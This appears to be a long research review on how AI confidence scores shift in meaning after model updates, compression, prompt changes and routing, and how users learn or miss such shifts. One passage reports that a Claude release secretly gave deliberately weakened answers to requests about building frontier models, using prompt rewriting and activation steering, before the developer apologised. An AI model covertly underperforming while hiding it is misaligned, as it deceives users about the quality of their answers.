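The token probabilities are the model's internal probabilities for the letters of the four options. They were far less well calibrated after post-training, although accuracy improved. In the smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

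The calibration of stated percentages also got worse, but their high ECEs overstate the error a user would see. The researchers asked the model for a separate percentage for each of the four options, three of which were always wrong, whereas a user normally sees a score only for the answer the model chose.

### From one release to the next

Few users see a base model, so comparisons between finished releases are closer to their experience. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and requested a confidence percentage with each answer.

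| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |

Calibration mostly improved, but not always when accuracy did. Accuracy rose by seven points from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 without a fall in calibration error, which then halved from 4.5 to 4.6 while accuracy hardly changed. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so a user who had learned to discount an earlier model's scores would have been wrong to do the same with Opus 4.6.

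Changing GPT-5's reasoning effort affected its calibration less. Its ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high, and these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The questions were unusual in that a quarter of them asked for facts a model could only guess, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The releases also have separate names, so people who choose a model by name know that it has changed. People who use an app built on the model may not notice if the developer switches to the new release without changing the app's interface.

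### Compression

Developers can make a model cheaper to run by storing its internal numbers less precisely, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. This is called *quantization*, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate. If its confidence doesn't fall too, the model becomes more overconfident.

*Bits or permutations* (2026) found this pattern in two small language models. At 16-bit precision, the smaller model had an average confidence of 68% in its chosen answers and was right on 49% of them. At 4-bit precision, its accuracy dropped but its confidence stayed about the same, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.182 to 0.332. The larger model's ECE rose from 0.240 to 0.284.

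The effect of quantization varies from model to model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little, though it dropped slightly at 4 bits and more for some combinations of model and task. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, which found that the damage to calibration differed between model families and that developers could repair it by adjusting the scores afterwards.

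*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), a study of models that connect images with text, found that compression often improved calibration in models trained on carefully selected data but worsened it in models trained on noisy web data. Compressing the part of the model that handles text did the most harm.

### New prompts, formulas and thresholds

A developer can change the scores without changing the model, by editing the hidden instructions that most applications add to each request. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) asked language models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added a request to reason before answering and a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these additions cut calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%.

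The fullest version of these instructions asked models to argue both sides first. Newer models kept their accuracy under it, but older models lost a significant amount. The same edit can therefore change only confidence in one model and both confidence and accuracy in another.

Small changes in wording may matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar requests for a confidence score on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the resulting scores. But a correlation, like an AUROC, does not change if every score rises by ten points.

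Changing the source of the score can have a larger effect. With the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B in chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got an ECE of 0.11 when they asked the model whether an answer was correct and used its internal probability of "true" as the score. The ECE was 0.41 when they asked it for a percentage instead.

The six models' stated percentages were also 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. A developer who moved the answers from one place to the other would therefore change the scores, even if the answers stayed the same.

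Sometimes a model update forces a developer to find a new source for confidence scores. According to Hsiao, Google's Gemini models supplied token probabilities up to version 2.5 Pro but not in 3.1 Pro. An application that computed its scores from those probabilities could not use the same method with the newer model.

Improving the formula for a confidence score can make users' old reading of it wrong, just as recalibration can. *Bits or permutations* reports that averaging probabilities over four orders of the answer options cut the smaller compressed model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.332 to 0.087.

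Some applications show a label instead of a number. Suppose the old version in the invented example marks its "90%" answers as "high confidence", and 90% of them are right. If the developer lowers the threshold to 80%, the label covers 700 answers, of which 590 (84%) are right. The label is now less reliable, although the answers and their scores have not changed.

### Routing to another model

A system can also send some requests to a different model under the same product name. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, did this for safety reasons. Separate AI classifiers checked incoming requests for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's outputs to train another). Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered the flagged requests.

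Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), promised that users "will be informed" whenever a request was switched to another model, which it said happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a longer safety document, shows that the notice depended on how people reached the model. Anthropic's own apps switched automatically and named the model that had answered. The interface for outside developers blocked the request by default and returned a reason. If developers turned on automatic switching, the response recorded the switch, but it was up to them to tell their users.

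Even when the average is low, the change can be large for some users, because routing depends on the topic. Suppose that "80%" answers are right 80% of the time when they come from the main model and 65% of the time when they come from the substitute. For someone with 5% of requests routed, an "80%" answer is right 79% of the time, a difference nobody would notice. For a biologist with 90% of requests routed, it is right 66.5% of the time.

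Anthropic at first hid one restriction on Fable 5, which gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure. The launch page did not mention this, but the blogger Simon Willison quoted a passage from the original system card stating that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, the methods included rewriting the prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

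Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within a day the company apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The system card's change log for June 11 records the replacement, an openly announced switch to an Opus model. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

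Goldman also mentions developers' complaints from earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and that it was worse afterwards. None of these accounts compares calibration before and after the change. The calibration measurements come from models with different names or from deliberate experiments. They therefore show that updates can change what a score means, but not how much any silent update to a commercial product has changed it.

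The closest evidence on Fable 5 comes from four factual tests in the Anthropic system card. They compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 had the better balance of right over wrong answers on all four tests, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them, largely because it declined to answer when unsure. A user who treats an answer, rather than "I don't know", as a sign of confidence would need to interpret that sign differently for each model. The tests did not include numeric confidence ratings, so they cannot show how much the meaning of "80%" differs between the two models.

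## How users learn what a score is worth and what an outdated reading costs

A change in what a confidence score means can mislead only people who had learned or assumed the old meaning. How much it harms them depends on how they formed their interpretation and whether the correct one would change their decisions.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

The experiment by Li and Steyvers provides the most direct evidence on how people learn what a numeric confidence score means. On each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and earned one cent if the judgment was correct. All the colours had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by learning which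 scores went with right answers.

The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 50% in all four groups, so that a participant who always answered "right" or always "wrong" would score about 50%. The groups differed in how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The median confidences below follow from the distributions the researchers used.

| Group | Median confidence, right answers | Median confidence, wrong answers | Judgments correct, trials 1–10 | Judgments correct, trials 41–50 |
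|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfidence | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved. Participants in the overconfidence group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed pattern, in which low confidence went with right answers, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. This applied to 44% of the reversed group and fewer than 15% in the other groups.

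The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that participants mainly had to find a cut-off. A user of the scan-reading aid, however, has to learn from a mix of right and wrong answers at every score.

### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers's model also specifies how each outcome changes baseline trust b and sensitivity w, the intercept and slope of the user's reading in log-odds. It first computes a prediction error:

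error = outcome − expected accuracy

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The error then changes both parts of the reading:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × error

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × error × log-odds of reported confidence

A user who reads every score literally starts with baseline trust b = 0 and sensitivity w = 1. For illustration, both learning rates are 0.1. The AI gives an answer with 90% confidence, which is 2.197 in log-odds, and the answer is wrong. The error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Baseline trust falls to −0.09, and sensitivity falls to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 2.197 = 0.802. The user's log-odds for the next "90%" answer are −0.09 + 0.802 × 2.197 = 1.67, so the user gives it about an 84% chance of being right.

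If the answer had been right, the error would have been only 0.1, and the expected accuracy of "90%" would have risen to about 90.5%. The same outcome also changes how the user reads scores that did not appear on that trial:

| Reported confidence | Expected accuracy before | After a wrong "90%" answer | After a right "90%" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
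| 80% | 80% | 74% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | 90.5% |

When a user expects 90% of answers with a given score to be right, a wrong answer lowers that expectation nine times as far, in log-odds, as a right answer raises it. If 90% are in fact right, the rises and falls balance out. If only 77% are right, as with the scan aid today, the falls outweigh the rises until the user expects about 77%.

This balance requires users to learn at the same rate from right and wrong answers. Suppose a user adjusts only baseline trust and reacts twice as strongly to errors as to successes. At a score where the AI is right 80% of the time, the user's expectation will settle around 67%, because the odds are halved from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. This user would underrate the AI even if it had never changed.

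Li and Steyvers found that people learned at different rates from right and wrong answers. In the overconfidence group, the rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones, while sensitivity changed almost entirely after right answers (0.55, compared with 0.05 after wrong ones). In the underconfidence group, both differences were reversed. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's calibration. The rates are estimates from a model that matched 75% of participants' individual judgments, so the exact values deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

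Participants' fitted readings of the scores changed a lot in 50 trials. Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfidence group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfidence group. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to between 2.7 and 2.9 in both groups. These values imply that, by the end, the average participant in the overconfidence group expected the AI to be right more often than not at scores above about 66%. The best cut-off was 75%, so participants had made most, but not all, of the necessary correction.

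In the reversed group, the people who learned the pattern reached an average sensitivity of −2.15, meaning they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so on average they had stopped distinguishing between high and low scores, even though the scores were still highly informative. Their estimated learning rate for sensitivity after wrong answers was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the learners.

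Each participant saw one fixed pattern throughout, so the experiment shows how people first learn what a score means but not how they relearn it after the meaning changes. The reversed group comes closest to relearning, because its members had to overturn an assumption they brought with them. But that assumption was a general expectation about confidence, not one they had spent months confirming with this particular AI. Li and Steyvers also point out that participants always got immediate feedback, worked for a single session and could not form their own opinion of the right answer.

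People may learn less when they only watch. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, had 60 people observe two fictitious human advisers over 120 trials, with the correct answer shown each time. The participants then made 60 bets in which the advisers disagreed, choosing between them without learning who was right.

When two advisers stated the same confidence but differed in accuracy, participants favoured the more accurate one by roughly the right amount. When the advisers were equally accurate but one was underconfident, participants preferred the well-calibrated adviser, even when that adviser's stated confidence was about four points lower. They should have preferred the underconfident adviser, even at a somewhat lower stated confidence. Participants had apparently learned how good each adviser was overall, but did not use what they had seen to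 correct the stated confidence.

Li and Steyvers's participants did better, possibly because they had only one adviser to follow, committed to a judgment before each outcome, and received feedback throughout. Another possible reason is that the advisers in Stanciu and Fiser's experiment were less miscalibrated. Real users are often more like the observers, since they may see outcomes during a trial period and then work without them.

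### One reading or several

To interpret scores accurately, users may need separate readings for different kinds of answer, such as the scan aid's "present" and "absent" calls after a base-rate shift. Li and Steyvers's model uses a single line for all answers, and their experiment had only one kind of question, so neither shows whether people can use separate readings for different kinds of answer.

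In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how much experience with one task affects expectations in another. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order, which produced the 7,200 estimates in the reanalysis mentioned earlier. Before each estimate, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

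Participants carried some of their expectations from one task into the next. Each extra ten points in a person's final expectation for one task went with about three extra points in their opening expectation for the next. The figure was about four points in a simpler analysis that adjusted less for some people giving higher ratings throughout. By the lower figure, a person who finished the picture questions expecting 90% accuracy would start the grammar task about 18 points higher than a person who finished expecting 30%.

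Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which is strict because a person who doesn't know how an AI performs on a new task could reasonably treat its record elsewhere as weak evidence. In this experiment, though, that record was a poor guide, since accuracy in one task did not make accuracy in the next more likely. A carry-over of three or four points in ten also means that people's expectations still reflected most of the difference between tasks. Another experiment, in which people bet on an AI's answers, also found signs that they formed separate expectations for different types of question.

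According to *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people generalize from an AI's results based on how hard the tasks are for humans, which may not match the AI's strengths. A person who sees an AI fail at something easy for people may therefore expect it to fail at harder tasks that it does well.

Presentation also affects whether users apply what they learn about one component to the others. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, simulated a smart home in which one component became less reliable. When a single voice spoke for the whole system, people's trust changed for every component. When each of the four components had its own voice, trust fell only for the one that had become less reliable. The number of voices did not affect how people relied on the system.

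Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared participants' changes of expectation with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes if the AI's accuracy is constant:

change = (outcome − expected accuracy) ÷ (n + t)

Here, t is the number of outcomes seen so far, including the latest, and n is the strength of the person's initial belief, expressed as a number of imagined earlier outcomes. The researchers estimated n by asking participants what they would expect after one right or one wrong answer. If the first answer is wrong, a person who starts at 80% with n = 10 should lower that expectation by 0.8 ÷ 11, or about seven points. On average, participants changed their expectations in the right direction, but by only about half the amount the formula gives.

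That average combines many unchanged estimates with fewer, larger changes. In their later reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that when participants changed their estimates, they did so by about 95% as much as the formula prescribes. This figure excludes every occasion when people left their estimates unchanged, so it does not show that they learn at nearly the ideal rate. People who never changed an estimate during a task started and finished about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. The others reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21.

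The Bayesian formula and Li and Steyvers's model treat long experience differently. In the formula, each new outcome counts for less as t grows, so the expectation becomes more precise if the AI stays the same but slower to adjust if the AI changes. Li and Steyvers's model has fixed learning rates, so a surprise on the hundredth trial moves the estimate as much as an equal surprise on the first. Ten trials per task are too few to show which better describes a user with months of experience. Participants' estimates were also about the AI in general, not about what a score of "80%" means.

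### What an outdated reading costs

A user who wants as many right answers as possible should follow the AI at a given score only if the AI is right more often at that score than the user is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses the term "switch point" for the confidence at which the two are equally accurate. An outdated reading of the scores leads to fewer right answers when it makes the user put the switch point in the wrong place.

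Following one of the scan aid's "80%" calls used to raise the user's accuracy by ten percentage points. It now lowers it by ten, because the aid is right 60% of the time on these calls and the user 70%:

cost per followed call = 70% − 60% = 10 percentage points

The loss comes only from cases where the user and the aid disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 "80%" calls. Since the disease is either present or absent, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. If the user is right on 70 of the 100 calls and the aid on 60, the user must be right in 20 of the disagreements and the aid in 10. A user who always defers to the aid therefore loses 20 right answers and gains 10.

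The aid's other scores have changed meaning too, but reading them the old way doesn't make this user's decisions worse. The figures below assume that the user is right on 70% of calls at every score, so the "90%" calls, now right 77% of the time, are still worth following. The user already preferred their own judgment on the "60%" calls. At a reported 70%, a user who takes the score literally would expect to do equally well by following the aid or working alone, and the figures assume that the user works alone.

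| What the user does | Right decisions per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|
| Follows every call | 601 |
| Follows "80%" and "90%" calls (outdated reading) | 681 |
| Ignores the aid | 700 |
| Follows only "90%" calls (updated reading) | 721 |

A user who keeps the outdated reading makes 681 right decisions per 1,000. That is 40 fewer, or four percentage points, than with an updated reading, and 19 fewer than with no aid. If the scores had kept their old meaning, following the "80%" and "90%" calls would have given 800 right decisions. Updating the reading would recover 40 of the 119 lost. The other 79 are due to the aid's lower accuracy.

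The size of the calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms decisions. The user's expectations are wrong by 13 to 24 points at every score, but all the harm comes from the 400 calls marked 80%. A specialist who is right 85% of the time alone would previously have followed only the calls marked 90%. Following them now would lower the specialist's accuracy on those calls by eight points, which means 24 more wrong decisions per 1,000. A specialist who is right 95% of the time alone would never have followed the aid, so would lose no accuracy.

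An outdated reading can also leave a decision unchanged when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, and the doctor has only the score to go on. The doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%. All the aid's positive calls are still above that threshold, so reading 60% as 80% does not change the decision. The misreading could still matter to a patient who wants to know the odds before agreeing to treatment.

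These calculations assume that users apply the switch-point rule exactly, which they don't. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues weighed the AI against themselves, but loosely. A ten-point higher expectation of the AI raised the odds that a participant would let it answer by about 21%, while ten points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If the scan aid's user follows only 70% of the "80%" calls, chosen at random, the average loss over all those calls is seven points instead of ten.

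### When the AI has improved

The mirror case is an AI that has become better than its user believes. Suppose that the user has correctly learned that the aid's "80%" calls are right 60% of the time, and now works alone whenever one appears. The developer then retrains the aid, and those calls are right 80% of the time again. The user, who has not heard about the improvement, still reads "80%" as 60% and gets 70% of the cases right:

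cost per rejected call = 80% − 70% = 10 percentage points

This is under-reliance, and the loss per case is as large as it was with the over-reliance in the first example. The user's results don't change after the update, so a clinic that tracked only the user's accuracy would miss the loss. The clinic would have to compare the aid's calls with the outcomes to detect it.

Bansal and colleagues replaced an AI that was 80% accurate with one that was 85% accurate. Users and the AI together performed worse if the new version made errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

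### Following too often or following the wrong calls

A user can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always in the cases where doing so helps most. The gap between this ideal and the best possible result is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The gap between the user and this ideal is *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell the cases apart.

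Guo and colleagues measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, but this simpler illustration counts all calls. The outdated user of the scan aid follows the 700 highest-scoring calls in every 1,000. Nobody who used the scores to choose 700 calls to follow could get more than 681 right, so the whole loss of 40 is reliance loss. The user still ranks the calls correctly and only needs to raise the cut-off from 80% to 90%.

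A user who follows the ideal number of calls, 300, but picks them at random gets about 670 right. That is 51 fewer than the ideal, and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. A user might start picking at random after losing all trust in the scores, like the non-learners in the reversed group. Moving a cut-off would not help until the user starts distinguishing between scores again.

The value of knowing what the scores mean also depends on the AI's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025) give a formula for the best accuracy a person can reach by switching between their own answers and the AI's. It uses the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the AI's discrimination. It has no term for calibration because Li and Steyvers assume the person knows how accurate the AI is at each score, in which case miscalibration is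 harmless as long as it preserves the order of the scores. Calibration matters in practice because users often don't know how accurate the AI is at each score, or their knowledge is out of date.

If a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 60% of the time, the formula gives a best joint accuracy of about 71% when the scores have an AUROC of 0.65, and about 78% when the AUROC is 0.85. A user who reads the scores correctly therefore gains more when the scores are highly informative. A user who applies an outdated cut-off loses some of that gain.

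### Measured effects on decisions

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how confidence labels affect decisions when the labels fit the answers and when they don't. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles on their own.

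Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when advice came with what the researchers call calibrated confidence, and by two points when the confidence was miscalibrated. With miscalibrated confidence, participants more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice and far more often kept a wrong answer despite right advice. They also rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful.

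Fregosi and colleagues call a single piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. But even a perfectly calibrated AI will sometimes be wrong at 90% confidence. Their comparison is closer to one between an AI whose scores separate right answers from wrong ones very well and an AI whose scores are higher when it is wrong, so the 18-point gap does not estimate the effect of poor calibration. Every participant also saw both kinds of advice from the same AI, in a fixed order and on different puzzles.

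People in the experiment acted on the labels. They tended to accept confident advice and reject hesitant advice, whether it was right or wrong. If a label's meaning changes and people keep responding to it in the same way, the change will affect the quality of their decisions.

Better calibration does not automatically change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan, and then saw the outcome. Recalibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, and the loan model improved by a similar factor. Recalibration alone did not bring decisions closer into line with the forecasts in either case.

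Nizri and colleagues further adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting they used, a stated 90% influences a decision as if it were about 79%. They made the probabilities more extreme to offset this effect. Participants' decisions then correlated more strongly with the forecasts, but their stated trust did not differ between the versions.

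A stronger correlation does not prove that the decisions were better, since Nizri and colleagues did not score them by their results. An exaggerated forecast is also deliberately miscalibrated. A user who tracked the outcomes might learn to discount it, and the exaggeration would then need to be adjusted again.

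## Whether users notice that a score's meaning has changed

A user who still interprets the scan aid's confidence scores the old way will keep getting some cases wrong that they could have gotten right, until something makes them doubt that interpretation. Only outcomes can raise that doubt. Evidence from outcomes builds up slowly even for someone who weighs it perfectly, and experiments suggest that people don't weigh it that well.

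### How much evidence a perfect observer needs

Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities: the aid's "80%" calls are still right 80% of the time, or their accuracy has dropped to 60%. A call has a 40% chance of being wrong if accuracy has dropped and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each wrong call doubles the odds that it has dropped. A call has a 60% chance of being right if accuracy has dropped and an 80% chance if it hasn't, so each right call multiplies those odds by 0.75.

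If the accuracy really is 60%, a typical 30 outcomes will include 18 right calls and 12 wrong ones. An observer who started from even odds would then have odds of

2^12 × 0.75^18 = 4,096 × 0.00564 = 23

or 23 to 1 in favour of a change. After only ten outcomes, six right and four wrong, the odds would have been less than 3 to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the average contribution of a single outcome:

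average evidence per outcome = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.105

The unit of evidence is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. The first term is negative because correct calls are evidence against a change. Odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% certainty, require ln 20 = 3.0 nats. At 0.105 nats per outcome, that takes about 29 outcomes.

Halving the drop in accuracy almost quadruples the number of outcomes an observer needs to detect it. If accuracy falls only to 70%, the average outcome provides 0.028 nats of evidence, and the observer needs about 106 outcomes.

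Starting the observer at even odds is also generous. An observer who thinks such changes are rare might start at a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. To reach 20 to 1, this observer needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 20 × 99 = 1,980. That is 7.6 nats of evidence, or about 73 outcomes for the larger drop.

These totals count only the "80%" calls whose outcome the user learns. If one case in ten shows that score, and the user learns the outcome of one in five of those, the user sees on average 10 × 5 = 50 cases for each outcome learned.

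| Accuracy of "80%" calls now | Nats per outcome | Outcomes needed from even odds | Cases | Outcomes needed from a 1% chance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.105 | 29 | 1,450 | 73 | 3,650 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 106 | 5,300 | 269 | 13,450 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 82 | 4,100 | 207 | 10,350 |

At 20 scans per working day, 1,450 cases take about three and a half months.

Most of the simplifying assumptions make the task look easier than it is. The observer knows how large the drop would be and when it would have happened, so counts only the outcomes since then. A user who keeps one running tally mixes old and new outcomes. If 160 of 200 earlier calls were right (80%) but only 18 of the latest 30 were (60%), overall accuracy is still 77%.

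The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent of one another and that the ones a user learns are typical. A doctor who hears back mainly about patients whose treatment failed would see too many wrong calls whether or not the score's meaning had changed. The figure of 29 outcomes is an average, and after that many, the odds would still be below 20 to 1 about half the time. The 20 to 1 threshold limits false alarms, because an observer who starts from even odds and watches an unchanged aid has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching it.

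Assuming that the observer ignores every score except "80%" makes the task look harder than it is. In the scan aid, all the positive calls became less accurate together. Someone who knew the whole pattern would get 0.098 nats from an average positive call, so about 31 outcomes at any mix of scores would be enough. Since "80%" calls make up 40% of the positive calls, one case in four would be a positive call, and 31 outcomes would take about 620 cases.

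Combining answers can also hide a change completely. A user who tallied together "present" and "absent" answers at 80% would never detect the base-rate shift, because the changes in the two kinds of answer cancel out.

### A test with hidden model changes

No published experiment appears to have taught people what an AI's scores mean, permanently changed that meaning without warning, and recorded when they noticed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, the closest study of hidden updates, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people could tell when one face-recognition model had replaced another.

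The researchers recruited 252 people online and gave each eight searches. In each search, the participant saw a portrait from the American Civil War and looked through a ranked list of similar faces for other photographs of the same person. For each search, the program randomly chose one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, without telling the participant which.

The list contained only faces with a confidence score above 50%, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The score measured how similar two faces looked, not the probability that they matched. At this threshold, the older model returned an average of 378 faces and the newer one 20. The newer model also retrieved more of the true matches (76%, compared with 54%) and ranked them higher. A face that scored above 50% was therefore much more likely to be a true match if it came from the newer model.

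After each search from the second on, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search. The screen showed details of both searches, including the number of results, the retrieval time and the participant's rating of the model's accuracy. Participants were right in 48.9% of the 1,764 comparisons.

| | Participant answered "different" | Participant answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
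| Model had changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Model had not changed | 61.6% | 38.4% |

Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at recognizing that the model had stayed the same. Their table suggests a simpler explanation. Participants tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed, and did so slightly more often when it had not. The published figures imply that the model had changed in about 56% of comparisons, so a participant who always answered "different" would have been right more often than the average participant.

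### What participants went by

The analysis found no significant link between participants' ability to tell the models apart and differences in the number of results, even though one model typically returned hundreds of faces and the other a couple of dozen. The researchers also slowed some searches by 12 seconds to see whether participants would use retrieval time as a clue, but it made no significant difference.

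Participants relied on their own impression of accuracy. The more their ratings of two searches differed, the more likely they were to say that the models were different. (The paper's methods section interprets the same coefficient in the opposite direction, so this result is less certain than the others.)

Impressions of accuracy depended heavily on the portrait. On a scale from −100 to 100, each match participants thought they had found raised their rating by about 23.5 points, and each face they judged to be a different person lowered it by about seven. Some portraits had no match in the database, so a search could go badly and the rating could fall with either model. The scan aid's user has the same problem, because a run of hard cases can make the aid seem worse.

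Averaged over all searches, participants rated the newer model 33.6 and the older one 18.3 without knowing which was which, so their ratings did reflect the models' quality. But their impressions contained too little information to reveal a switch between one search and the next. Over hundreds of cases, such impressions might add up to a justified suspicion. Participants got no better at spotting changes over their seven comparisons.

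### Changes in behaviour and results

Participants worked differently with the newer model even though they could not identify it. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results, and their odds of calling a face a match were 46% higher. They seem to have responded to the results they saw rather than to any belief about the model. Those who thought the model had switched scrolled through two more results than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of faces they compared or the time they took.

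The newer model's better output improved participants' results only a little. They found 62.6% of the true matches in its lists and 56.1% in the older model's. With either model, about 81% of the faces they called matches were correct. In searches with no true match, their rate of false matches did not differ reliably between the older model (25.4%) and the newer one (27.5%).

Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their figures for true matches count only those the model retrieved. One of the newer model's main advantages was that it retrieved more true matches, so the total gain was probably larger.

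The experiment is only indirect evidence about outdated readings. The model could change with every search, so participants had no time to learn what a score meant under either model and had no established reading to go out of date. Long-term users would have more experience to compare with the new behaviour, but a silent update would not prompt them to consider whether the model had changed, as participants had to do after every search.

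### Experienced users who knew about the new model

Mohanty and colleagues also studied people who had used the older model in practice. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in photographs from the war, added the newer model in April 2023 and gave users a button to switch between the two. Ten active users each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary.

They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27 and a combination for 19. Seven of the ten favoured the newer model overall. One reported "little difference between the two", although the number of results often differed by hundreds.

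The users also disagreed about what had changed. Some thought the newer model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another trusted the older one to use a wider range of features. Two suspected the older model of giving extra weight to hats. Another thought the newer model had begun to read writing on the photographs. Two users found the older model slower, although the retrieval times were identical, and one of them attributed this to its longer lists.

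Knowing that a model is new therefore did not give these users a shared or accurate idea of how it differed. The group was small, and the researchers collected opinions about usefulness but did not test whether users' expectations at particular scores were right. Still, these users knew the old model well and had both versions side by side, which is more help than most users get after an update.

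### Judging an AI without learning the outcomes

Many users seldom find out whether the AI was right, so they need another way to judge it. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people without information about a model's performance rely on it more when it agrees with them more often in cases where they feel confident.

How well this works depends on the user's own accuracy. Suppose that the scan aid's accuracy on "80%" calls drops from 80% to 60%, and that the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

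agreement = (user's accuracy × aid's accuracy) + (user's error rate × aid's error rate)

For a specialist who is right 95% of the time, agreement falls from 77% to 59%. By the same method as before, the specialist needs about 37 calls to move from even odds to 20 to 1. For a user who is right 70% of the time, agreement falls only from 62% to 54%, and the user needs about 226 calls.

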